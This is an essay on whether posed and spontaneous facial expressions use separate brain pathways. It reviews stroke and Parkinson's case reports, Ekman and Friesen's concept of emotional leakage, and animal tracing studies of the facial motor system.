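# Voluntary and emotional pathways to the face, and whether emotional leakage depends on them

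## Leakage and the claim of two pathways to the face

*Volitional type of facial palsy associated with pontine ischaemia* (Töpper, Kosinski and Mull, 1995) describes a 57-year-old man hospitalized in Aachen after a stroke. When his doctors asked him to bare his teeth, the left corner of his mouth drooped, but when he laughed, both sides moved evenly.

Neurologists have written about this contrast since at least 1924. They have also seen the reverse pattern, in people who can bare their teeth on request but whose smile at a joke is weak on one side. Many researchers explain both patterns with a two-pathway account, in which voluntary and emotional commands reach the facial muscles by partly separate routes through the brain. Others favour a single-network account, in which one connected set of brain areas produces both kinds of movement. The two-pathway account also interests psychologists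 because it offers an explanation for why a feeling can show on someone's face while they are trying to hide it. If emotion reaches the muscles by a route that people cannot fully control, some of it should show despite their efforts.

A posed facial movement is one that a person makes on request or by decision. A spontaneous movement is one that an emotional event sets off without a decision. A smile that someone decides to give a friend is therefore posed, even if the affection is real. Doctors can test both kinds of movement in a few minutes. Miele, Lavorgna and colleagues (2022), in *Emotional facial palsy*, recommend that the examiner first look at the face at rest, then ask the patient to raise the eyebrows, shut the eyes hard, show the teeth, purse the lips as if to whistle and puff out the cheeks. The examiner then tells funny stories and watches the smile. Weakness only in posed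 movement is volitional facial paresis, and weakness only in spontaneous movement is emotional facial paresis.

### Leakage and deception clues

Ekman and Friesen (1969) introduced the terms "leakage" and "deception clue" in *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception*, where they asked what a psychotherapist can learn from a patient's body beyond the patient's words. The terms distinguish two ways a deception can fail. A deception clue shows an observer that someone is deceiving but not what that person is hiding, while leakage reveals the hidden information itself. Suppose a frightened job applicant is trying to look confident. If his smile lasts too long, the interviewer may sense that he is pretending without knowing what he is hiding, and the smile is a deception clue. If fear crosses his face and the interviewer recognizes it as fear, the fear has leaked.

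Ekman and Friesen thought that people could leak a past deed or a plan as well as an emotion, and could do so through the hands and feet as well as the face. A fist, for example, may betray a wish to attack. Deceivers may not notice the leak, and may even be hiding a feeling from themselves that an observer can see. But Ekman and Friesen limited leakage to people who want the deception to succeed. They excluded people who half want the truth to come out, such as those who hope to be caught or who let a resentment show while keeping the option of denying it, because these people are conveying a message in a convenient way.

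Such people must hold back the signs of what they feel, which Ekman and Friesen called inhibition. Usually they must also put on another expression, which the two called simulation, because a face that suddenly goes blank is itself suspicious. Inhibition can require help from other muscles. Ekman and Friesen wrote that a neutral face will probably not hold back uproarious laughter if the joke continues, and that a person does better to set the jaw, bite the lip or press the lips together.

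Most easily recognized facial expressions last less than a second, often about half a second. Micro-expressions are so much shorter that untrained observers usually miss them. A complete micro-expression contains all the muscle movements of an emotion such as anger, in a fraction of the usual time. It counts as leakage because an observer who catches it can tell that the person is angry. If the person cuts the expression off early, the observer may see only that something stopped, which makes it a deception clue. Ekman and Friesen concluded that the face is "equipped to lie the most and leak the most", based on how fast it moves and how closely people learn to monitor it.

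Charles Darwin described leakage before it had that name. In a passage that Ekman and Friesen quote, he wrote that when a person tries to hold back the movements that habitually go with a state of mind, the muscles "least under the separate control of the will" are the most likely to move anyway, and observers recognise their movements as expressive. He added that suppressing one habitual movement may require other slight movements, which are also expressive. Biting the lip fits this description well. Ekman and Friesen complained that Darwin did not clearly say which movements the will can control and which it cannot.

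The two-pathway account gives a different kind of answer from the one Darwin's wording suggests. Darwin distinguished muscles by how easily they can be controlled voluntarily, whereas the two-pathway account distinguishes voluntary commands from emotional ones. The muscle around the Aachen patient's mouth failed when he was asked to move it but worked when he laughed, so no ranking of muscles by voluntary control can describe what had happened to him.

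### From the muscles to the brain

Dozens of muscles move the human face. On each side, the facial nerve carries signals to them from the facial nucleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. According to Rockefeller University's *How the brain creates facial expressions*, this nucleus houses the motor neurons that control the facial muscles. Every command to these muscles, wherever it starts, has to pass through those neurons. Damage to the nerve, or to the whole nucleus on one side, should therefore weaken posed and spontaneous smiles alike. Any separation between two pathways has to lie upstream of the nucleus.

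According to the review *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, the fibres for voluntary facial movement come from the primary motor cortex and the ventral premotor cortex, two areas on the outer surface of the frontal lobe. They descend in the corticobulbar tract, which runs from the motor areas of the cortex to the brainstem. For emotional expression, the review points to the amygdala and the hypothalamus, two structures deep in the brain that are involved in emotion and influence the facial nucleus mostly through other cells. It also points to the cingulate motor cortex, on the inner surface of the hemisphere, which receives strong input from the amygdala and sends its own fibres directly to the nucleus. Emotional expression therefore involves the cortex too, although popular descriptions often place its source below the cortex.

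The two sets of sources overlap. *Structural neuroanatomy of human facial behaviors*, which maps them, distinguishes a somatic motor system from an emotional motor system but places the facial nucleus and the supplementary motor area, another region on the inner surface of the hemisphere, in both. *The amygdalo-motor pathways and the control of facial expressions* describes other ways the face can move, through reflexes and through pattern generators, which are groups of cells, mostly in the brainstem, that produce fixed sequences of movement.

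Doctors look at the mouth because a stroke on one side tends to spare the forehead and weaken the opposite corner of the mouth. The muscles of the upper face receive voluntary commands from both halves of the brain, while those of the lower face receive them mainly from the opposite half. The Aachen patient's stroke was on the right, in the upper part of the pons (the middle section of the brainstem), and his mouth drooped on the left.

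### What a double dissociation licenses

A single patient who loses one ability and keeps another cannot establish that the two depend on different parts of the brain, because the lost ability may simply be more demanding. If a brain had only one route to the face, which could deliver 100 units of drive, and a posed grin took 60 units and a laugh took 40, then a stroke that cut the supply to 50 would prevent the grin but not the laugh. The patient would look just like the man in Aachen, despite having only one route.

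A double dissociation adds a patient with the opposite loss, who can still grin but cannot laugh. Damage to the imaginary brain cannot produce this pattern, because any damage that leaves fewer than 40 units already prevents the grin. The second patient may always have found laughing harder than grinning, but this objection is less convincing for the face than for most abilities, because the weakness usually affects one side and the other side shows the patient's normal grin and laugh.

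A double dissociation supports the inference that one part of the brain is necessary for normal posed movement but not for spontaneous movement, and that another part is necessary for spontaneous movement but not for posed movement. This rules out the simplest one-route account but leaves a good deal open.

A double dissociation between posed and spontaneous facial movement does not rule out shared parts, because two pathways can be separate for most of their length and still pass through the same structure. It also doesn't show where the pathways are separate. Töpper and colleagues needed a scan showing where the damage was to argue that the fibres are still separate in the upper pons. Nor does a double dissociation show how the parts work together in a healthy brain. Two areas may both take part in every smile and constantly influence each other, and damage to one may still impair posed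 movement more while damage to the other impairs spontaneous movement more.

Recent work in monkeys shows that this last possibility remains open. *Neural Synchrony Links Sensorimotor Cortices in a Network for Facial Motor Control* (2025) reports that five areas of the frontal cortex each send fibres directly to the facial nucleus, an arrangement that would suit independent control by each. Yet its abstract concludes that the cortex does not control the face through independent inner and outer streams and that the areas work as one interacting network. A supporter of the single-network account can accept every case in the neurological literature and dispute only what the two-pathway account infers from them.

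Anatomy aside, these patient reports don't show how well a healthy person can stop a movement that an emotion has started. The patients were not hiding anything. A doctor asked them to make a movement or made them laugh, then looked at which movements they could produce.

### The argument from two pathways to leakage

The step from the patients to everyday concealment can be set out as four claims.

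1. Posed and spontaneous movements use partly separate pathways.
2. The voluntary pathway cannot fully block the emotional one.
3. So some emotional movement escapes when a person hides a feeling.
4. So leakage depends on the split between the pathways, and a system without such a split cannot leak.

Papers differ in how strongly they claim that the pathways are separate. Two papers on smiles, *The portrait of Dorian Gray* and *The Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Facial Movements Reveals the Left Side*, state in almost the same words that people can change their expressions voluntarily or involuntarily because two anatomically separate pathways exist. *Spontaneous Facial Expressions and Micro-expressions Coding*, a review of work on micro-expressions, goes further and describes the two systems as entirely independent before the facial nucleus. The argument for leakage requires only that the pathways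 be partly separate.

The claim that the will cannot fully block emotional movement does not follow from separate pathways, since the will might still be able to shut off the emotional one completely. Some restraint does seem to exist. Miele and colleagues describe the voluntary motor areas as constantly holding emotional movements in check, and they say that after damage to these areas the emotional movements can become exaggerated on the weak side. The argument for leakage requires that this restraint be incomplete in healthy people. The reviewers of micro-expressions suggest that the independence of the two systems may explain a different limit, that nobody can produce a true emotional expression at will. If they are right, emotions are hard to fake but could still be easy to hide.

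If both claims are true, some emotional movement will escape, at least when the feeling is strong enough to move the face. Whether this movement counts as leakage in Ekman and Friesen's sense depends on what an observer could read from it. A flicker at the corner of the mouth that could be amusement, contempt or a twitch reveals very little and is at most a deception clue.

According to the first three claims, two pathways are enough to produce leakage when one has imperfect control of the other. The fourth claim is that leakage requires two pathways, and evidence that a cause is sufficient does not show that it is necessary. A creature with a single route to its face might begin to smile before it had decided to hide its amusement, or might not notice that it was smiling. Ekman and Friesen did not make the fourth claim in their 1969 paper. Anyone who does make it would also have to show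 that nothing with a single route to its output, whether an animal or a machine such as a language model, can leak what it is concealing.

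## Patients who lose one kind of facial movement and keep the other

The claim that posed and spontaneous facial movements use partly separate pathways came from observing patients, who still provide the most direct evidence for it. According to Müri (2015), in *Cortical control of facial expression*, the neurologists Bechterew and Nothnagel were already speculating about the anatomy behind the contrast in the 1880s. Researchers still use much the same method, with better equipment. A doctor watches the face of a patient whose brain has been damaged by a stroke or tumour, and a scan shows where the damage is.

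### What the bedside test compares

When a doctor asks a patient to bare his teeth and then makes him laugh, both movements use the same muscles and the same nerve. If the corner of the mouth stays down on request but rises in a laugh, the fault must lie above the facial nucleus.

But the two movements also differ in force, which the doctor has no way of matching. A patient can try as hard as he likes to bare his teeth, while the force of his laugh depends on the joke and on how he feels in the week after a stroke. In *Voluntary and spontaneous facial mimicry toward other's emotional expression*, Kang, Derva and colleagues (2019) used electrodes to record from the muscle that lifts the corner of the mouth while 20 healthy volunteers watched two-second films of faces. The muscle was about seven times as active when the volunteers imitated a joyful face as when they only watched one. A real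 laugh is much more vigorous than this faint response to someone else's smile, so the gap at the bedside is probably smaller, and a hearty laugh may well exceed a half-hearted grin.

The doctor also can't be sure that the laugh is spontaneous. Patients smile politely at their doctors' jokes, and a polite smile is a posed movement. Conversely, a patient asked to smile may think of something funny to help himself.

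Observers can also disagree when they judge facial movement by eye. In *Investigating smiling asymmetries in Parkinson’s disease through the whistle–smile reflex* (Martini, Paparella and colleagues, 2026), four specialists in movement disorders watched films of people's mouths and judged whether a smile had appeared. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.66 for patients with Parkinson's disease and 0.54 for healthy people. They could replay the films, which a doctor at the bedside cannot do. Healthy faces are also slightly uneven. Müri cites a review of 49 experiments which concluded that the left side of the face takes a larger part in emotional expression than the right, so a slightly weaker right side in a natural smile may be normal.

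These problems hardly matter when one corner of the mouth stays still in one test and rises fully in the other, but they matter much more when the asymmetry is mild.

### Faces that fail on request

Later case reports regularly cite the Norwegian neurologist G. H. Monrad-Krohn's 1924 paper on volitional and emotional weakness of the face. Töpper and colleagues cite it for the observation that emotional contractions on the weak side are sometimes exaggerated, which Miele and colleagues attribute to the loss of voluntary restraint. If a single pathway drove both kinds of movement, reduced drive through it might spare the laugh but should not make it larger than before. However, a normal laugh could easily look exaggerated to an observer who has just seen the same side fail to grin.

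*Localization of emotional and volitional facial paresis* (Hopf, Hopf and Müller-Forell, 1992) reported 11 patients, four of whom had volitional facial paresis. One of the four had damage to the motor cortex. The other three had damage within the cerebral hemisphere to the pyramidal tract, the large bundle of motor fibres that descends from the cortex.

The Aachen patient's stroke was lower down. His left arm and leg had suddenly become weak. A CT scan eight hours after onset showed nothing wrong in the brainstem, but an MRI scan 14 days after the stroke showed a large lesion in the right upper pons. The lesion reached the front surface of the pons, stopped at the midline and left the back part, called the tegmentum, intact. Töpper and colleagues inferred that the fibres for voluntary movement run through the damaged front part and that the emotional signals travel elsewhere.

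In 1996, neurologists in Tübingen described a teacher, also 57, with nearly the same condition as the previous patient but on the opposite side. Over a few days the teacher became unsteady, then had trouble speaking and swallowing, then lost strength in the right arm, leg and face. The teacher could not whistle or smile on command, but smiled and laughed normally. An MRI scan showed a single lesion in the left half of the pons, which again left the tegmentum intact. An unusual brain or an unnoticed second lesion might explain one such case, but is much less likely to explain two with matching damage and matching facial losses on opposite sides.

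Both strokes also weakened an arm and a leg. In 1998, another group described a patient with a much smaller stroke in the middle of the pons, who had volitional facial paresis alone. They stimulated the patient's brain magnetically through the skull and confirmed that the stroke had affected the fibres for the face but not those for the tongue and limbs. Dawson, Hourihan and colleagues (1994), in *Separation of voluntary and limbic activation of facial and respiratory muscles*, had already found a split between voluntary and emotional activation of the facial and breathing muscles after a stroke in the front of the pons.

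Another patient, a man with probable multiple sclerosis, could not voluntarily move the lower face on one side, but the same muscles contracted strongly in an emotional situation. His doctors proposed that the cortex normally restrains cell groups in the midbrain, the section of the brainstem above the pons, and that the disease had removed this restraint. Miele and colleagues, who place his lesion in the front of the midbrain, write only that he kept an unusual degree of involuntary movement. A recording from the muscles could have shown whether his emotional movements were larger than normal or just surprisingly intact. Multiple sclerosis also tends to damage the brain in several places, so it is risky to attribute his symptoms to one lesion.

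### When both sides of the brain are damaged

The most severe form of volitional paresis affects the whole lower face. Doctors call it Foix-Chavany-Marie syndrome, after the French physicians who described it in 1926, although a German doctor named Magnus had reported a case in 1837. It usually results from damage to the operculum, the folds of cortex that cover the insula, on both sides of the brain. Patients cannot deliberately open their mouths, show their teeth, puff out their cheeks or speak, but they can yawn, laugh and cry.

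Ranke, Sachs and colleagues (2026), in *Foix-Chavany-Marie syndrome with an unusual presentation*, describe a 64-year-old woman who had recovered fairly well from a left-hemisphere stroke several years earlier. After a new stroke in the right hemisphere, she could not speak. For up to three days her jaw was clamped so tightly that her doctors could not examine her mouth properly, and they considered a seizure or stress. Once her jaw relaxed, they found weakness on both sides of her face that went away when she laughed. They filmed this, so other neurologists can check their judgement. Ranke and colleagues put the number of cases described so far at nearly 200.

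*A Rare Case Report of Neuroimaging, Electrophysiological, and Dynamic Laryngoscopy Studies* (Xia, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who had the same difficulty with his eyelids. For nearly a month after his stroke, he could not keep his eyes shut for more than one to three seconds. Sometimes he closed them with his fingers, but they opened again as soon as he let go. Yet he blinked normally and his eyes stayed fully closed during sleep. When his doctors stimulated the nerve above the eye to trigger a blink, the responses on that side were normal, but the usual response on the opposite side was missing. Xia and colleagues concluded that the brainstem and facial nerve were working but that signals from the cortex were not reaching them properly. By the eighteenth day of treatment he could keep his eyes shut for over a minute lying down, and five months after the stroke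 he could also do it sitting up.

Xia and colleagues list laughing and crying among the abilities he kept. But they record that his illness began with pseudobulbar affect, in which people laugh or cry in outbursts that don't match what they feel. Such a laugh shows that the face can still move without a voluntary command, but it is weaker evidence that the normal emotional pathway is intact.

Some diagnoses of the syndrome do not rest on a test of both kinds of movement. Sanker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Atypical Presentations of Foix-Chavany-Marie Syndrome (FCMS) in Stroke*, describe two men, aged 66 and 48, whose strokes had not damaged the operculum on both sides. The younger man's damage was entirely in the internal capsule, a band of fibres deep in each hemisphere that carries motor commands downward. The patients could not afford further scans. Sanker and colleagues treat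 the paralysis of face, tongue and throat as confirming the diagnosis, and their case descriptions do not mention either man laughing or crying. The paper is also inconsistent about when the older man fell ill, giving two days before admission in the abstract and three months in the case description. Cases like these count toward the nearly 200 published, but they add little evidence that voluntary and emotional movement can be lost separately.

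The better-documented cases raise a different difficulty for the two-pathway account. These patients can still laugh, but they also keep a wide range of other movements that happen without a decision, such as yawning, blinking and closing the eyes in sleep, and these are not emotional expressions. The same contrast also occurs outside the face. *Analysis of muscle synergy and gait kinematics during regain of gait function* describes a 49-year-old man with a small stroke near the top of the left hemisphere who could not contract the muscles of his lower right leg on purpose but could still walk. After about two months of training, he could walk outdoors and his stride had lengthened from roughly 99 to 146 centimetres, but he still could not contract those muscles individually.

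Volitional facial paresis shows that deliberate commands can fail while other signals still reach the facial muscles, but it does not establish that emotion has its own pathway. Neurologists need patients who specifically lose emotional movement to show that.

### Faces that fail in laughter

Such patients exist, but Müri writes that they are far rarer. Hopf and colleagues reported seven, with damage in these places:

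- the white matter of the frontal lobe, in one patient
- the striatum (part of the basal ganglia, deep structures that help regulate movement) and the neighbouring internal capsule, in one
- the front and outer part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, together with the insula, in one
- the back of the thalamus, in two
- the back of the thalamus together with the operculum, in one
- the inner part of the temporal lobe together with the insula, in one

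All seven patients could move their faces normally on request. None of their lesions was in the motor cortex, and the lesion sites only partly overlap with those that cause volitional paresis. A two-pathway account predicts this pattern.

In their review of cases, Miele and colleagues found emotional facial paresis most often after strokes in the front and outer part of the thalamus. They also cite a patient with a stroke in the striatum and internal capsule but no damage to the thalamus, and patients with strokes on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, in the cingulate cortex or the supplementary motor area. Brainstem cases are rarer and include tumours at the back of the midbrain and strokes in the back of the pons, whereas the strokes of the Aachen patient and the Tübingen teacher were at the front. In one unusual case, a stroke in the lower brainstem weakened spontaneous movement on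 the same side of the face as the damage. Miele and colleagues suggest this happened because the fibres had already crossed over.

Müri warns that lesions often include more than one important structure, which can make findings inconsistent. For example, the insula was damaged in two of Hopf's seven patients, which might suggest that emotional expression depends on it. But Ranke's patient also had damage to the right insula, and the left side of her face moved when she laughed. Either the insula is not essential, and damage to the thalamus and temporal lobe explains Hopf's two cases, or the strokes damaged different parts of the insula. Findings on the operculum are also inconsistent, since it was damaged in one of Hopf's patients with emotional paresis and is the usual site of damage in Foix-Chavany-Marie syndrome.

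| Lesion site | Patients | Movement lost | Movement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex | One, Hopf and colleagues | Posed | Spontaneous |
| Pyramidal tract inside the hemisphere | Three, Hopf and colleagues | Posed | Spontaneous |
| Front of the right upper pons | Aachen patient, Töpper and colleagues | Baring the teeth, on the left | Laughing |
| Front of the left pons | Tübingen teacher | Whistling and smiling on command, on the right | Smiling and laughing |
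| Front of the midbrain | Man with probable multiple sclerosis, Miele and colleagues | Posed, lower face on one side | Strong movement in emotion |
| Operculum on both sides | Woman of 64, Ranke and colleagues | Posed, both sides | Laughing |
| Right frontal and parietal cortex, with an old lesion deep in the left hemisphere | Man of 60, Xia and colleagues | Posed, including holding the eyes shut | Laughing, crying, blinking, closing the eyes in sleep |
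| Frontal white matter | One, Hopf and colleagues | Spontaneous | Posed |
| Striatum and internal capsule | One, Hopf and colleagues | Spontaneous | Posed |
| Thalamus, alone or with the insula or operculum | Four, Hopf and colleagues | Spontaneous | Posed |
| Inner temporal lobe and insula | One, Hopf and colleagues | Spontaneous | Posed |
| Back of the pons | Cases cited by Miele and colleagues | Spontaneous | Posed |

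Damage to a single route to the face could also produce emotional paresis. In the imaginary brain with one route, losing the laugh meant losing the grin, but only because each movement either happened or failed. Real movements vary in strength, and a muscle can contract only so far. Suppose a stroke reduces the drive to the left side of the face by a fifth. When the patient is asked to bare his teeth, he strains, and both corners of the mouth move as far as they can, so the reduced drive has no visible effect. When he smiles mildly at a joke, the muscles work well below their limit, and the smile is lopsided. His doctor then records normal posed movement and weak spontaneous movement.

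This explanation fails for a patient whose left side stays still through a hearty laugh, because losing a fifth of the drive would not stop that side from moving. It is more plausible for a slight lag in a gentle smile. Doctors could test this explanation by asking the patient to pose a smile about as small as the natural one and checking whether that is lopsided too. The routine that Miele and colleagues recommend doesn't include this step.

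People with temporal lobe epilepsy come to doctors' attention for reasons unrelated to their smiles. Those with scarring in the inner temporal lobe often show emotional paresis on the opposite side of the face, and some researchers have proposed using this sign to work out which side of the brain the seizures come from. If the weak side of the smile is reliably opposite the scar, normal facial asymmetry cannot explain the weakness, because that asymmetry should not depend on which side of the brain is scarred.

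### The masked face of Parkinson's disease

Reduced emotional expression is much more common in Parkinson's disease than after strokes. The disease destroys cells that supply the basal ganglia with dopamine, a chemical messenger, and it slows movement throughout the body. Many patients blink less, smile less and seem unmoved, which doctors call a masked face or hypomimia. *The Story behind the Mask* (Bianchini, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2024) quotes the nineteenth-century neurologist William Gowers, who described the typical face as "unchanged by any play of emotion".

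Patients with a masked face can often still move their faces on request, so the condition looks like emotional facial paresis on both sides. The loss does not seem to come from a lack of feeling. According to *Problems with Facial Mimicry Might Contribute to Emotion Recognition Impairment*, Simons and colleagues showed amusing videos to patients and healthy people. The patients said they were about as amused as the healthy people, but their faces were significantly less expressive.

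Parkinson's disease weakens posed facial movement as well as spontaneous movement. If it weakened only spontaneous movement, it would be excellent evidence for two pathways, with many thousands of patients instead of a few dozen. Kang and colleagues compared 20 patients, who had stopped taking their dopamine drugs at least 12 hours earlier, with the 20 healthy volunteers whose responses to filmed faces they had recorded. When participants imitated the faces, the patients' muscles responded much less. The patients' mouth-muscle response to joy was 37 percent of the healthy group's during imitation and 40 percent when participants only watched, so the disease had weakened deliberate and spontaneous smiling by nearly the same proportion.

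The overall difference between the groups was significant when people imitated the faces but not when they only watched. This does not necessarily mean that the disease affects voluntary movement more, because the responses to watching were so small in everyone that a difference between groups was harder to detect. Even when only watching, the patients responded significantly less to joyful faces in the mouth muscle and to sad faces in the brow muscle. Watching was also a weak test of emotional movement, since seeing a stranger's face for two seconds stirs much less emotion than hearing a good joke.

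Other measurements of posed expression agree with these. Kang and colleagues summarize studies in which patients posed expressions more slowly and with smaller movements. In one, the movements were slower for all six emotions tested and smaller for four. In another, healthy observers found patients' posed happiness, anger and sadness harder to recognize. Bianchini and colleagues add that patients move their mouths more slowly and less far when they repeat syllables, a task that involves no emotion.

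Martini and colleagues found a cleverer way to prompt a spontaneous smile. Healthy people who whistle at a doctor's request often smile immediately afterwards, perhaps because the request seems odd in a medical examination. At least three of the four specialists saw this smile in 16 of 22 healthy people (72 percent) but in only 22 of 50 patients (44 percent), whom the researchers filmed while the patients' medication was working best. However, the proportion of patients without the smile has varied, from almost 80 percent in an earlier study by some of the same researchers to 56 percent in this one. More than a quarter of the healthy group did not smile either, so a missing smile is weak evidence about any one person.

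Although Parkinson's disease usually affects one side of the body more than the other, the patients' weakened smiles were symmetrical more often than healthy people's (59 percent against 25 percent), and the more expressive half of the face was unrelated to which side of the body was worse affected. A stroke patient's healthy half of the face can serve as a comparison, but patients with Parkinson's disease generally have no healthy half, so researchers must compare them with other people.

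A second experiment by Simons and colleagues, described in *Problems with Facial Mimicry*, bears more directly on leakage. Participants had to pose an expression that did not match a smell, such as smiling while they smelled something foul. Patients were worse than healthy people at masking the negative expression with the positive one. If Parkinson's disease reduced only spontaneous movement, patients should have found this easier, because their faces would have shown less disgust. The disease may also weaken posed smiles, or it may weaken the ability to hold expressions back, but the result does not distinguish between these explanations.

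Parkinson's disease is poor evidence for separate pathways because it reduces both voluntary and spontaneous facial movement. Doctors may notice the loss of spontaneous movement more because people make spontaneous expressions all day and seldom have to smile on command.

### How far the cases can be trusted

The evidence for a double dissociation comes mostly from strokes, with some from tumours and epilepsy, and the numbers are small. Hopf's series, which includes both kinds of paresis, has 11 patients. The nearly 200 published cases of Foix-Chavany-Marie syndrome have accumulated since the nineteenth century, and they all show the same half of the dissociation, in which patients lose voluntary movement but keep emotional movement.

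Doctors also choose which patients to write about. Journals want reports on patients whose mouths droop only when they bare their teeth or only when they laugh, not on ordinary stroke patients whose mouths droop in both cases. The literature is therefore full of clean splits between the two movements, and it cannot show how often damage in a given place produces one. A single well-documented patient is enough to show that a split can happen, but this bias makes splits look more typical than they are.

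Emotional facial paresis may seem rarer than it is partly because doctors seldom test for it. Miele and colleagues call it a rarely explored sign, and a doctor who asks every stroke patient to show his teeth but never makes him laugh will miss it entirely. Volitional paresis shows up in the routine examination, and the doctor then only has to notice that the patient's smile looks better during conversation.

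Neurologists disagree about how often patients lose one kind of facial movement and keep the other. Bianchini and colleagues write that damage to the motor areas often spares emotional movement. Töpper and colleagues, who reported a patient with such a split, say that the "overwhelming majority" of patients with damage to the descending motor tracts in the hemispheres lose both kinds. The first statement is about the cortex and the second is about the fibres below it, and neither includes a count.

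Töpper and colleagues concluded that emotional signals to the lower face, like voluntary ones, come mainly from the opposite half of the brain. They addressed the objection that both halves might send emotional signals, since laughter moves both sides of the face together, and that the Aachen patient's undamaged left half might therefore have driven his whole laugh. They reasoned that, in that case, people with damage higher up on one side should also keep their laughter, and most don't.

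That reasoning supports their reading of the Aachen case, but it relies on the fact that most strokes in the hemispheres abolish both movements, which fits the two-pathway account less well. The two sets of fibres may run so close together there that a typical stroke destroys both. Or posed and spontaneous movements may share much of their machinery in the hemispheres, so that only an unusually placed lesion separates them cleanly. We cannot tell which by counting patients without scans precise enough to show which fibres each stroke cut.

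A better count would still help. Miele and colleagues cite a study that compared brain scans with symptoms in 70 patients with strokes in the lower brainstem, so collecting a large series is feasible. Doctors would need to film every patient who arrived with a stroke in the relevant areas, both while baring their teeth and while laughing, and have people who had not seen the scans judge the films.

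## The nerve routes from the brain to the face

The strokes described so far show where damage can remove one kind of facial movement and spare the other. But strokes destroy tissue indiscriminately, so they give only a rough picture of the connections. Anatomists can map the connections more directly in animals by injecting a tracer, a substance that nerve cells absorb and carry along their fibres. After a few days, they kill the animal, slice its brain and look for the tracer under a microscope.

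### How tracing works

Some tracers travel along a nerve fibre in the same direction as its signals, so injecting one into the motor cortex shows where the cells there send their signals. Others travel backwards, so injecting one into the facial nucleus shows which cells send signals to it. Hopkins and Holstege (1978) used both kinds in *Amygdaloid projections to the mesencephalon, pons and medulla oblongata in the cat*. In 26 cats they injected an enzyme from horseradish at places between the hypothalamus and the lower brainstem, and it travelled back to cells in the amygdala. In six cats they injected a radioactive amino acid into the amygdala and followed it forward to the ends of the fibres.

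Tracers like these normally stay inside the cell that absorbed them, so each injection reveals one link. Rabies virus passes from cell to cell, against the direction of the signals. In *Cerebral cortical control of orbicularis oculi motoneurons*, researchers injected the virus into the muscle that closes the right eye in rhesus monkeys and examined the brains four to six days later. The virus had infected motor neurons in the right facial nucleus, and by the fourth day it had reached cells in the cortex. The virus crosses more links over time, so researchers need the brains examined earliest to tell which cells are the fewest links from the motor neurons.

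Tracing can also give inconsistent results. When anatomists studied how rats move their whiskers, a tracer injected into the motor cortex showed no fibres reaching the facial nucleus, but a tracer injected into the nucleus travelled back to a few cells in the motor cortex. The forward tracer may have missed a sparse connection, or the backward one may have spread into neighbouring tissue. Either way, the backward tracer labelled many more cells in the brainstem than in the motor cortex, so a rat's motor cortex probably moves the whiskers mostly through other cells.

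Most of what anatomists know about the human routes comes from strokes, surgery and electrical stimulation during surgery. They cannot inject tracers into people and then section their brains, so they fill the gaps with findings from monkeys, cats and rats.

### The motor neurons for each part of the face

Within the facial nucleus, the motor neurons for each muscle lie together in a column, and the columns form groups. Müri describes a lateral group that controls the muscles of the mouth, a dorsal group that controls the muscles around the eyes, and a medial group that controls the muscles of the ears. In humans, the lateral group is the largest and the medial group is small. Fibres that end in only one group can directly move only the part of the face that group controls.

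The nerves that carry information back to the brain also matter for leakage. Limb muscles contain muscle spindles, sensors that register how far the muscle has stretched, but facial muscles appear to lack them, so the brain has to work out what the face is doing from sensors in the skin. People trying to suppress a smile may therefore have poorer information about the mouth than about a clenched hand. They could leak amusement without noticing, whether or not emotion has its own route to the muscles.

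### Five face areas in the cortex

Robert Morecraft and colleagues mapped the cortical areas that send fibres to the facial nucleus in macaque monkeys, and found two on the outer surface of each hemisphere and three on the inner surface. Müri and *The amygdalo-motor pathways and the control of facial expressions* both rely heavily on this map, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

| Face area | Surface of the hemisphere | Muscles it mainly supplies | Side of the face | Direct fibres from the amygdala |
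|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary motor cortex | Outer | Lower face | Mostly opposite | None listed |
| Ventrolateral premotor cortex | Outer | Lower face | Mostly opposite | Yes |
| Supplementary motor area | Inner | Upper face | Both | Yes |
| Front cingulate area (M3) | Inner | Upper face | Both | Yes |
| Rear cingulate area (M4) | Inner | Upper lip | Mostly opposite | Yes |

The primary motor cortex also sends some fibres to every other group in the nucleus, on both sides, so the table shows only its main targets.

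The amygdala sends fibres to the ventrolateral premotor cortex and the supplementary motor area, both of which Müri counts as essential for voluntary movement, so its connections do not neatly separate emotional areas from voluntary ones. The two cingulate areas are more plausibly emotional, since Müri describes them as points where signals about emotion may enter the motor system. The front one also sends fibres to brainstem centres that regulate the body's automatic functions, so it could help produce both a frightened face and a racing heart.

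Sources disagree about where the fibres for the upper face end. Müri writes that the supplementary motor area and the front cingulate area both supply the upper face through the medial part of the nucleus, but elsewhere in the same review he assigns the medial group to the ears. According to *Analysis of Upper Facial Weakness in Central Facial Palsy*, a study of stroke patients, the front cingulate area supplies the upper face through the dorsal and intermediate groups. In the rabies experiment, the virus from the eyelid muscle infected motor neurons only in the dorsal group, which supports that group's importance. If the supplementary motor area reaches mainly the medial group, it may contribute more to moving a macaque's ears than a human forehead. The front cingulate area is therefore the safer candidate for an inner area that moves the human brow.

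Some evidence about the same areas in people comes from surgery. *The amygdalo-motor pathways* cites patients from whom surgeons removed part of the inner surface of a hemisphere, including the rear cingulate area. Their smiles were impaired, except when they smiled voluntarily. Müri reports on 11 patients who had a supplementary motor area removed. Only removal of the left one caused facial weakness, perhaps because the left area controls both sides of the face. In another series, removing the face area of the motor cortex in the non-dominant hemisphere did not paralyse the face, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that strokes there can. Müri warns that many such patients have slow-growing tumours, so their brains may have reorganized before the operation.

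Great apes and humans have a thicker facial motor cortex than macaques and more direct fibres from the cortex to the facial nucleus, and their facial movements depend most on the primary motor cortex. These differences affect voluntary control, so a map based on macaques may understate how much direct control the human cortex has over the face.

### Why a stroke usually spares the forehead

When a stroke destroys the motor cortex on one side of the brain, the forehead can still move. Neurologists have traditionally explained this by saying that the upper face receives signals from both halves of the brain, so the other side can take over.

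The map of five face areas suggests another reason why a stroke can spare the upper face. The middle cerebral artery feeds the two outer areas, and the anterior cerebral artery feeds the inner ones. A blockage of the middle cerebral artery can therefore destroy the areas that mainly send nerve signals to the lower face but spare the inner areas that send them to the upper face. Müri favours this explanation. Tracing studies in monkeys in the 1980s also found that the motor neurons of the upper face receive very little direct input from the motor cortex on either side, so they should lose little input when a stroke destroys that cortex.

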